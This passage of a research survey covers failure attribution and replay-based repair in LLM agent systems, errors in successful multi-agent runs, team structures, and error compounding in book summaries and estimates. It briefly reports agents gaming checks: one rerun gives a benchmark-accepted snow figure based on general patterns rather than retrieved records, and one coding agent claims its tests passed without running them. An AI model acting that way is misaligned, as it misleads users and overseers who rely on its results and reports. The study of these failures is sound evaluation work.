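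A rerun can produce an accepted answer without fixing the original problem. One task asks how often New Year's Eve was snowy in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather records. In a rerun, the agent answered 30%, which the benchmark accepts, but noted that it had based the figure on general historical patterns.

Luan and colleagues also tested a targeted repair. A model and a set of rules check each step for symptoms such as a broken constraint or repeated actions. When they find one, the system replays the run up to that point and adds an instruction to fix the problem. A single attempt repaired 20.1% of the failures. The same kind of replay from a random step, without evidence about the symptom, repaired 3.7%, so luck probably explains less than a fifth of the successes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the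 gain came from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the control into the score. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and writes to customers, and a program checks the final state. Another model reads a failed run, chooses one step and replaces the agent's action there. It can't send the agent any advice, because the benchmark removes or shortens free text in the new action. The original agent then finishes the task five times with the new action and five times with its own original action at the same step. The score is

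causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The test covered 13 models and 62 failures. The agent succeeded 55.8% of the time with Grok 4.7's edits and 4.5% of the time with the original actions at the same steps. This difference of 51.3 points, the causal repair, was the highest of any model, and the lowest was 32.3 points. None of the differences between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired.

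The control has to start at the same step as the edit. When Canale and Soulis replayed the runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded, about six times the rate at the steps Grok chose. Restarting from an early step probably lets the agent redo much of its work, while a late restart often comes after the harmful error. If they had used the random-step figure as the control for every edit, Grok's score would have been 28 points.

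In one 44-step run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the program found the email to the customer missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none with the original step. A benchmark based on labels would accept only one of these steps. A tenth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed, compared with two of five with the original refund. A score without this control would not have shown that the edit did harm.

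Ma and colleagues did not replay runs without edits as a control. They compared DoVer with two methods that give feedback only after the final answer. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failures it was tried on, but neither restarts the run from the middle. If unedited replays succeeded 27.7% of the time, about 19% of guesses would count as confirmed by luck, close to the 21% that DoVer achieved. If they succeeded 4.5% of the time, only 0.6% would. The success rate of unedited replays on DoVer's tasks is unknown, so its rescue rates are upper limits on what the edits achieved.

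Qi and colleagues' test has a similar gap. They gave the agent TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis of each failed run and let it try again, which raised the average success rate on three sets of tasks from 78.1% to 88.9%. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt alone. Asking a model for the faulty step with a simple prompt raised the rate to 87.3%, so TRAJDEBUG's more elaborate tracing added only 1.6 points.

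Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model could repair errors during a run. The model saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out and could replace one of them, without knowing whether the run would fail. The test included 62 failing runs and 25 successful ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five models, intervened in 59 of the failing runs and raised their success rate by 45.5 points, with only two false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it could read the whole failed run. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. A model's skill at finding decisive errors afterwards is therefore an uncertain predictor of r, the chance that it would repair them in time.

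### Restoring the exact state

A replay tests an edit only if everything before the edit matches the original run. The messages in a log aren't enough to recreate that, because an agent also depends on things like the pages open in its browser. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs, so they ran the tasks again and saved the full state at each step.

Luan and colleagues record every response from the model and the tools. To replay a run from a chosen step, they restart the system and return the recorded responses for the earlier steps, after checking that each request matches the original. From the chosen step onwards, the model and tools respond live. This restored the earlier steps exactly, but the original failure came back in only 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% when the whole task was rerun from the start. Most replays had only two or three earlier steps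 to restore, so nearly everything could still vary. External services can also respond differently, as when Wikipedia answered a request normally in one original run but rejected it in the replay because there had been too many requests.

In ReplayRCA, the entire environment is a simulation without randomness. The program repeats the recorded actions and continues only if every response is identical to the original.

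Replays can differ even when the responses are identical. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, payment and music apps. With the benchmark's declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the recorded text, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did. Without the reset, 22 of the 26 additional runs differed only in the printed text, mostly in the expiry times of login tokens, and the other four differed in the database.

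One run passed all the checks with both settings but ended in a different state with each. The agent had logged in 20 times. With the declared settings it received 20 different tokens, but the resets made every login produce the same token. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked with the declared settings, but with the resets the logout had cancelled the only token, so the app rejected the change. A correct repair could fail for the same reason, although Liu and Lu did not test any repairs.

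### Repairs that only work together

Replaying one edit at a time works when one error caused the failure. With two errors, it can find no decisive error or more than one. Suppose someone reports the car park in the gravel example as 200 square metres instead of 100, and someone else reports the depth as 10 centimetres instead of 5. Either error alone raises the calculated need to 16 tonnes, so correcting only one still gives the wrong answer, "no", and neither error is decisive even though both are fatal.

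The smaller errors of 120 square metres and 7 centimetres are the reverse case, because they change the answer only together. Neither is fatal, but correcting either one is enough to fix the answer, so both are decisive and blaming the earlier one is only a convention.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, therefore look for every minimal set of repairs, one that restores success when no smaller part of it would. The first example has one such set, {area, depth}, and the second has two, {area} and {depth}. These sets are related to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, because a set of repairs has to break every cut set that occurred in the run.

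A run of 66 steps, the average in ReplayRCA, has 2,145 pairs of steps. Testing each step and each pair five times would take about 11,000 reruns. Li and colleagues' method, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, reduces this number with a graph of which messages depend on which. It discards messages that could not have influenced the failure, then replays the run with each remaining message corrected on its own. If correcting one message makes the run succeed, that correction is a minimal repair, and the method skips all pairs that contain that message. It tests the other pairs only if the two messages come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both feed into some later step.

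The method was tested on 90 small symbolic workflows, in which a planner passes work to two solvers and a fourth agent combines their results. A third of the workflows had one error, a third had two errors that both needed repair, and a third had two errors where repairing either was enough. The method found the complete set of minimal repairs in all 90 cases, with an average of 25.3 replays instead of the 56.3 needed to test every message and every pair of messages. Testing one message at a time got none of the cases that needed both repairs right, but every case in the other two groups.

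The results were the same in 24 cases with real agents running on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method found every set of repairs with 10 model calls instead of 21. A model that only read the log was right in a third of the cases, and in none of those that needed a joint repair.

These perfect scores show that the search works as designed, but not that it would work on real failures. The researchers inserted the errors themselves and replaced them with the known correct messages, so the method never had to work out a repair. They also tried 30 workflows with two errors on the same path that both needed repair. The method does not test such pairs, and it returned no answer for any of the 30 workflows. In a decomposition tree, a wrong subanswer and a mistake in the step that combines it with others would be such a pair.

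The method also depends on a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the dependencies, the method found exactly the right sets in 55% of cases, down from 100%. In 73% of cases, at least one true repair was still among the messages the method could consider, but missing links had removed other repairs from the search or hidden that two branches met. A decomposition tree's parent-child links are known, so this problem should arise mainly where nodes also share something outside the tree, such as a notes file.

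## Errors inside successful runs of multi-agent systems

Failure attribution covers only failed runs, but agents also make mistakes in runs that end with the right answer. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) counts implicit failures, which are errors that did not decide the outcome on their own, in 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. At least one occurred in 140 of the 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of the 1,570 failed runs (75.2%).

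### How the errors were counted

The runs come from nine system-benchmark pairs, including Magentic-One on GAIA questions, a web-browsing system called WebWalker, and teams that answer mathematics or multiple-choice questions. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the record of each run and marked every specific mistake that it judged had not determined the outcome by itself. It did not have the right answers, so it had to guess which errors were decisive.

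The definition of an error is broad. Failed tool calls, which often have causes outside the agent's control, make up 24.5% of the 3,044 errors, and unnecessary actions make up 16.4%. In one such action, an agent dealt with a cookie notice instead of opening the page it had already found, which wasted a step but added no false information. Actions that were wrong for the situation account for 23.0%, invented information for 15.3% and faulty reasoning for 8.6%.

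Two people checked Gemini's labels in 45 runs. Of the 73 errors that both reviewed, they both accepted 64 and never both rejected one. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, although they agreed on only five of these. In some long programming runs, for example, Gemini missed that an agent claimed its tests had passed without having run them. Three other models then labelled a separate sample of 90 runs. Gemini had found 157 of the 174 errors that at least three of the four models marked, but fewer than three models marked about 30% of the errors that Gemini labelled.

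The gap between 54.3% and 75.2% partly reflects differences between the systems. HyperAgent, which fixes software bugs, failed in all 223 of its runs and averaged 3.5 recorded errors per run. ChatDev, a team that answered multiple-choice questions, succeeded in 23 of its 42 runs, and Gemini marked one error across all 42.

### What the agents did about their errors

Gemini also labelled how the agents handled each error.

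| What happened to the error | Successful runs | Failed runs | Share of all errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 34 | 585 | 20.3% | A web agent opened the wrong page, found nothing there and went to the right one |
| The same agent worked around it | 23 | 412 | 14.3% | An assistant's algebra led to an impossible equation, so it wrote a program to search for the answer |
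| The orchestrator stepped in | 36 | 262 | 9.8% | An agent failed to extract a video, and the Orchestrator had WebSurfer search for the information instead |
| Another agent repaired it | 4 | 38 | 1.4% | A tester wrote tests that would have crashed, and a reviewer corrected them |
| Later steps used it unrepaired | 51 | 485 | 17.6% | A browser returned contradictory claims about places, and later reasoning relied on them |
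| Trivial | 77 | 1,037 | 36.6% | An agent repeated a failed action without changing anything |

The agents repaired or worked around 45.8% of the errors. Some of the repairs probably fixed errors that were inconsequential rather than recoverable, but the labels don't record which errors would have made the root answer wrong if left alone.

The trivial group also mixes different kinds of error. Duplicate work and ignored actions are inconsequential, but repeating a failed call until it works is a kind of repair. Gemini also put errors in this group if the run stopped soon afterwards or the record was too unclear to classify them.

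The agent that made the mistake did 76% of the 1,394 repairs, an orchestrator 21% and another agent 3%. If each agent's work is one node, an agent's own corrections lower its error rate e, and only the 11.2% of errors that an orchestrator or another agent repaired count towards the repair rate r.

### Errors that nobody repaired

Of the 225 errors in successful runs, 51 (22.7%) went into later steps unrepaired, but the final answer was still right. These errors were inconsequential or, at worst, quality-lowering. The human reviewers found a similar case in which an agent solving a school mathematics problem assumed a number without basis and used it in later reasoning, but the team still got the right answer.

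Luck may explain some of these cases. Of the 258 successful runs, 58 were on MMLU, whose questions have four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. An error that went unrepaired in one run might be repaired in another. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly notes that the errors it calls unrecoverable are only those from which no recovery was observed.

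The share of unrepaired errors was lower in failed runs, at 17.2%. This count excludes decisive errors, which include any unrepaired error that ruined a run by itself. Only failed runs have decisive errors, so the lower share does not mean that ignoring errors helps.

The effect of the 485 unrepaired errors in failed runs is also unclear. Some were probably harmless, but others may have combined to cause a failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has a separate category for runs that fail without a single decisive mistake. In such a run, every error could count as non-decisive even though together they ruined the answer.

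For the same reason, the table can't show what share of errors is fatal. If each of the 1,570 failed runs contained exactly one decisive error, decisive errors would make up 34% of the total. In the 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues labelled, one error in 7.6 (13%) was critical. Much of this difference may come from how many minor errors the annotators counted.

### Repairing errors that supposedly did not matter

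If an error did not decide the outcome, repairing it alone should rarely turn a failure into a success. Huang, Narechania and Sinha tested this on seven system-benchmark pairs, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs of each. When they had too few suitable runs, they generated new ones with Qwen3.6-27B.

For each labelled error, the system was restored to its state just before the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a corrected version of that step, and the agents continued from there. As a control, the agents also continued from the same state with the original step. The table shows how often each kind of replay turned a failed run into a successful one, and how often successful runs stayed successful.

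| System and benchmark | Failures rescued, original step | Failures rescued, repaired step | Gain in points (95% interval) | Successes kept, original step | Successes kept, repaired step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | 27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3% | 96.7% |
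| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7% | 40.4% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2% | 39.2% |

Repairs clearly helped in four pairings, by 23 to 46 points. The intervals aren't corrected for the seven comparisons, but all four gains remain significant after a rough correction. The other three results are compatible with no effect. With MathChat on GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems, replays that kept the original step rescued 42.1% of the failures, so chance could explain most of the successes after a repair.

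On the two benchmarks with the longest tasks, Magentic-One and MrlX succeeded again only 36.7% and 40.2% of the time when they continued a successful run from an unrepaired error. One success despite an error is therefore weak evidence that the error is usually harmless.

The four clear gains conflict with the labels. If correcting one error turns a failed run into a successful one, that error was decisive under the replay definition. One explanation is that Gemini misclassified many decisive errors, which is plausible because it did not know the right answers.

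Another explanation is that the replacement step did more than repair the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger than the models in these teams, and a single corrected step on an MMLU question can contain the whole solution. Gemini was prompted to fix only the named error, but the experiment did not test whether it made other changes. A control in which Gemini rewrote a step with no labelled error would help separate the two explanations. On GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus, where an answer usually takes many steps, the repairs had no clear effect.

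Another experiment suggests that the errors give some information about the outcome. The team had the system attempt each task up to 16 times, and a model that did not know the right answer scored each attempt by the number and seriousness of its errors. On 132 GAIA questions, the attempt with the lowest score was correct 26.5% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a random attempt. On 64 GSMPlus problems, the gain was only four percentage points, or fewer than three problems.

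### Stronger models

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs in which one of three somewhat newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered difficult research questions. Two models proposed possible errors in each run, and human experts checked them. The experts did not count failed searches, abandoned guesses or mistakes that the agent repaired. Even so, 36.9% of successful runs contained at least one error, as did most failed runs.

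Under this stricter definition, more than a third of the right answers came from runs with an unrepaired error. In *MASIF* the comparable figure is at most 20%, since the 51 unrepaired errors can have affected at most 51 of the 258 successful runs. The tasks and labelling differ too much to show whether newer models make more such errors, but errors in successful runs clearly occur with newer models too.

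The most common error in the research runs was missing evidence, but it was less associated with failure than several rarer errors, such as skipping a check or settling on the wrong candidate. This makes sense because a claim without evidence can still be true. When it is, the error is inconsequential for a user who only needs the answer, but it lowers the quality of the result for a user who needs to verify it.

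Repairing one error is often not enough if the model makes many others. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tracked agents that built and corrected business spreadsheets. On financial models, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of the tasks where it made any, but completed only 9% of those tasks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error at a similar rate, 50%, but completed 45% of the tasks correctly.

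Stronger models may not be better at correcting each other. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models working together reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that large models give more persuasive reasons, so the next agent is more likely to defer. More deference would lower the repair rate r even as the error rate e falls.

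### Hierarchies, chains and flat teams

The structure of a team determines which agents can see an error. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its role description so that it would introduce subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

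Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The paper also tested only two systems of each kind, and the faulty agent had a different job in each.

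Some inserted errors improved the results. In one programming task, the researchers added a mistake to a function just below an existing one. A second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. A subtle error was more dangerous in another case, where the reviewing agent accepted a bug because a comment claimed it had been corrected. In the two systems where the researchers compared roles, a faulty agent that gave instructions did more harm than one that carried them out.

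Adding checks to a chain of three agents removed almost all the damage from a faulty coder. The coder's errors lowered the team's score on programming tasks from 76.2 to 43.3. When every agent could challenge the others' work and an extra agent inspected all messages, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. On runs without a faulty agent, the team scored 76.8 with the same checks, so false alarms did no measurable harm.

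The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to a senior agent that sees several agents' answers to the same subtask. In one system, for example, two agents debate a question and a judge decides. A decomposition tree usually lacks this advantage. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the children in a tree of agents normally work on different subtasks, so they provide no redundancy, and the parent needs all of them to be right. In fault-tree terms, such a hierarchy is an OR gate.

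*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same total computing budget. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both. The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4.

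Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the tokens that agents used, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, so the factors are not ratios of failure rates. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also proves that splitting a task among n independent agents can multiply the probability of failure by at most n, and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents.

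Checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average in the three kinds of team where agents could check each other's work, while independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. But centralised teams succeeded about as often as a single agent (46.3% against 46.6%). They needed almost four times as many turns, which left less of the fixed budget for the task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%.

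An orchestrator can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in teams of different shapes and fitted a model of how it spread, similar to models of infection. Depending on the formula, the fitted rate of spread was 0.67 or 1.00 in a team built around a central agent and 0.37 or 0.39 in a decentralised team. The error eventually reached the whole centralised team and 98% of the decentralised one.

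Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the reverse of the earlier ranking when messages were lost, delayed or damaged. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with such a fault, chains in 3.3% and hierarchies in 3.2%. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in failure. The team still succeeded in 1,457 runs where the fault disrupted later steps, about one in ten of such runs.

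Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage over chains and hierarchies came from one stage, the handover of evidence to the agent that makes or checks the final decision. When that message was lost, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two. When the fault affected an earlier request or a tool's reply, the difference was less than one point. The final agent in a flat team could often get the evidence another way, but in chains and hierarchies the lost message was a single point of failure.

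The two studies probably rank hierarchies so differently because the senior agent had several answers to compare in the 2024 experiment but depended on a single message in the 2026 one. The number of routes information can take to the final step seems to matter more than whether the team has a manager. Changing to a flat structure fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures in a matched set of runs, whereas changing the language model fixed at most 4.5%.

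Faults that removed part of a message were the hardest to notice, and 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign. Zhou and colleagues also tested recovering lost evidence from another source. This worked as long as one route was unaffected, but failed when the same fault reached all of them.

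## Summarising a book piece by piece: errors that only lower quality

Agents in the previous experiments either passed or failed each task. That scoring does not suit a summary of a novel, because every summary leaves out most of the book, and one with a wrong name in it can still be useful. Most errors in summarising lower the quality of the result but are not fatal.

### OpenAI's tree of summaries

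In an early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels using a decomposition tree (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). GPT-3 could then read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this with the results until one summary covered the book. Most trees had four levels. Each call also included earlier summaries from its own level so that the model could follow the story.

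People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that call. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which took over 12 hours per book, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7.

The ratings for full books were significantly lower than those for any single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this, because a full-book rating reflects the errors from every level, while the other ratings cover only one call's work. They say that errors at lower levels compound at each merge. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as raters judging more strictly after reading the whole book. But two other results suggest that errors carry over to higher levels. More training on the passages alone generally improved the ratings at the next level up. And when a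 second model answered questions about a story, it scored 21.0 for word overlap with the right answers if it read the summaries just below the top, and 18.5 if it read only the final summary.

One final summary of the novel *Transcendent Kingdom* has the heroine's brother Buzz die of an overdose, and later Nana as well. The human-written summary has one brother, Nana, and one overdose, so the model probably failed to notice that two parts of the tree described the same death. The readers gave this summary 3 out of 7. They reported confusion between characters as the most common and serious problem, followed by a failure to pick out what mattered. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

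### Whether merging adds errors

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested merging on stronger models. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1 to summarise 151 court documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. They compared merging with a single pass over as much of the text as the model could read, and with a version of merging in which each step also received sentences that a separate program had picked from the source.

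The table gives two scores out of 100. "Support" measures how well the source backs up the summary. "Match" measures how closely the summary's facts agree with those in an expert's summary, and omissions and extra claims both lower it.

| Model and texts | Support: one pass | Support: merging | Support: merging with source | Match: one pass | Match: merging | Match: merging with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
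| Small model, court documents | 79.3 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Small model, books | 60.7 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Large model, court documents | 77.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 41.5 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Large model, books | 57.9 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

Merging lowered the small model's support by five to six points but made almost no difference to the large model's. A second measure of support hardly changed for either model. Merging also improved the match with the expert's summary in every row, partly because the single pass had to cut off the end of the longest texts. So there is little sign that merging amplifies false claims much in a capable model.

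Source sentences helped only when the merging step received them along with the summaries. When they replaced the summaries, the large model's match on books fell from 42.2 to 23.5, although support rose slightly. The resulting summaries tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions.

Ou and Lapata also checked every claim in the large model's summaries of one novel.

| Method | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
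|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with source sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| One pass | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The percentages for merging with and without the source would fit summaries of 22 claims each, which would make the difference between them three claims. The balance between contradictions and inventions is also uncertain. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that 95% of the unfaithful content in summaries of book-length texts was material that does not come from the source.

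### How details disappear

Omissions are harder to count than false claims, because every summary has to leave things out. *SAUCE* (2026) shows the effect of errors from earlier steps, in a case where software transcribed and translated a telephone conversation before it was summarised. "Buying a car and learning to drive" became "planning to purchase a car". As errors accumulated, the summaries became more generic, so they covered much less of the conversation but stayed mostly true. *LOOMSUM* (2026) describes a similar failure, called grounded omission, in which the source supports every statement but the summary misses the main points.

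*ConCise* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to avoid repeated rewriting. Once a model has summarised a fact, further rewrites can keep or lose information about it but can't add any, unless the fact appears again in new material. A short path to the top of the tree therefore helps, as it does in the search for a single fact. If each rewrite loses 1% of details, 96% survive the four levels of a book tree. In a running summary that the model rewrites after each of 200 passages, only 13% of details from the first passage survive.

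Lost details can be hard to put back. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that looks for claims missing from its summaries and reinserts them over several passes. The number of missing claims stayed high and even rose, partly because the system rewrote the summaries from scratch on each pass. The count may be too high, since the system can fail to recognise a claim that a summary has merged into a more general statement.

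### Adding up the losses

If a summary counts as right only when it contains no errors, most summaries are wrong. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) found at least one invented or distorted statement in 70.3% of 192 dialogue summaries. But nearly every type of error affected only one sentence on average where it occurred. A 70% failure rate doesn't distinguish a summary with one bad sentence from one that is wrong throughout.

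A better measure is how much quality each error costs. Suppose node i errs with probability e_i, and an error there takes h_i points off the final score on average. If the losses add up, the expected loss is

e_1·h_1 + e_2·h_2 + … + e_N·h_N.

The harm h_i takes the place of criticality. The sum gives the average loss even if the errors are correlated, because correlation changes how much the loss varies between runs but not its average.

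Suppose the final summary of a book should make 20 points, each worth 5 marks out of 100 and each drawn from a different one of the 200 passages. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the three main kinds of error differ.

| Error | How often | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf omits one of the 20 points | 10% for each of 20 leaves | 5 | 10 |
| A leaf makes a false claim | 5% for each of 200 leaves; one claim in ten reaches the top | 10 if it reaches the top | 10 |
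| The root gives 8 of the 20 places to side plots | 20% | 40 | 8 |

The average score is 72, although the chance that none of these errors occurs is only about three in a million. Halving the rate of omissions at the leaves would raise the average by five points, while halving the root's error rate would raise it by four and require improving only one call.

If one node omits a detail, the merging steps cannot restore it unless they have access to the source or another passage repeats it. The damage stays small, though, and may be less than five points, because the merging step can use the space for the next most important detail.

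A false claim can spread. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance. GPT-3, given only that passage, summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". The input to later calls on the same level may then mention an engagement. The false claim is also more likely than the truth to survive merging, because a proposal matters more to a plot than a dance. If each of three merges keeps an ordinary detail one time in eight and a proposal 80% of the time, the ordinary detail reaches the final summary one time in 512 and the proposal about half the time.

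Wrong emphasis at the top affects the whole summary, even if every statement in it is true. This can also happen when no single node makes an error. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that grows over many chapters but shows only in small details. Splitting the book makes the summary miss a main theme, even though leaving out each detail is correct at its own leaf.

### Errors that partly cancel

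The losses in a summary mostly add up, but errors in a numerical estimate can offset each other. For example, you could estimate how many tonnes of gravel a county's households lay on their drives each year by multiplying six estimates: the number of households, the share with a gravel drive, the average area, the depth, the weight of a cubic metre, and the share of drives renewed each year.

Suppose each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2, meaning that one standard deviation of its error is a factor of 2 on a logarithmic scale. If all six errors went the same way, the product would be off by 2^6 = 64. But on a logarithmic scale the errors add, and independent errors add as the square root of their number. The typical error of the product is therefore

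2^√6 ≈ 5.5.

If the errors follow a normal distribution on that scale, the answer is within a factor of 10 about 82% of the time and off by a factor of 64 or more only 1.4% of the time. If you look up the number of households and the weight of gravel, four uncertain factors remain, the typical error falls to a factor of 4, and the answer is within a factor of 10 about 90% of the time.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested whether people estimate better this way. It asked 280 people to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the US each year, either directly or by estimating the factors. For the six quantities of seven digits or more, estimating the factors reduced the median error from a factor of 27 to 8.5. (The paper describes a gain of about 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting the error ratios, not dividing them.) For the four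 smaller quantities, it increased the median error from a factor of 3.4 to 10.5. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a review, reports that decomposition reduced error by 35% on average.

Breaking an estimate into factors helps only if the factors are easier to estimate than the answer. They were not easier for annual immigration from Argentina. People disagreed about each factor as much as about the total, and their median estimate of the US population was off by a factor of 1.97. Using factors raised the error from 4.9 to 47.

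### Shared bias and gross mistakes

Errors cancel only when they point in different directions. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With six such factors, it would be three times too high. If every part of a sum is 20% too high, the total is also only 20% too high, which helps explain why *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns about correlated errors especially in products. If the errors of the six gravel estimates had a correlation of 0.3, the typical error would be a factor of 15, and the answer would be within a factor of 10 only 61% of the time. If the errors were identical, it would be within a factor of 10 only 42% of the time. When the calculation divides by one of the factors, a shared bias partly cancels.

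Language models share biases across questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and all of them tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. If this also happens with the factors of an estimate, a product of six small numbers could contain six overestimates. Asking again does not solve the problem, because repeated answers to a question had mostly the same error, and combining 30 of them reduced it by a median of only 1.7%.

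One gross mistake is also fatal in practice, because errors in the other factors almost never cancel it. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that an earlier paper by Armstrong and others printed 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other papers repeated the figure without question. If one of six factors is off by 1,000 and the other five are typically off by 2, the answer is within a factor of 10 only about 0.15% of the time.

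### When small losses become failures

Grading against a threshold turns a loss of quality back into a right or wrong answer. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) notes that one science contest awards full points for an estimate that has the right order of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as correct if it is within a factor of about 3.2 of the truth.

For a product of n independent factors to be within a factor T of the truth 90% of the time, the typical error of each factor can be at most

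T^(1/(1.645·√n)),

because a normally distributed error stays within 1.645 standard deviations 90% of the time. If all the errors are identical, n replaces √n. The table applies this to six factors.

| Answer must be within a factor of | Success rate if each factor is typically off by 2 | Error allowed per factor for 90% success, independent errors | Error allowed per factor for 90% success, identical errors |
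|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 3.2 | 50% | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| 1.1 | 4% | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Losses that add up behave similarly. Suppose each of 200 nodes can make a mistake that lowers the summary's score by one point, and users accept a summary that loses at most ten points. If nodes err 2% of the time, over 99% of summaries are acceptable. The share falls to 58% at a 5% error rate and 7% at 8%. For 90% of summaries to be acceptable, the error rate can be at most about 3.5%, compared with 0.05% if users accept no mistakes.

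Testing one error at a time would not reveal this threshold, because no single error causes failure, so every node has a criticality of zero. Errors at any 11 nodes together do cause failure, and errors at fewer do not, which makes every set of 11 nodes a minimal cut set.

The choice of threshold can considerably change the apparent failure rate. Just over 5% of the summaries from Wu and colleagues' best model scored 6 out of 7, as did some human-written summaries, and more than 15% scored 5.

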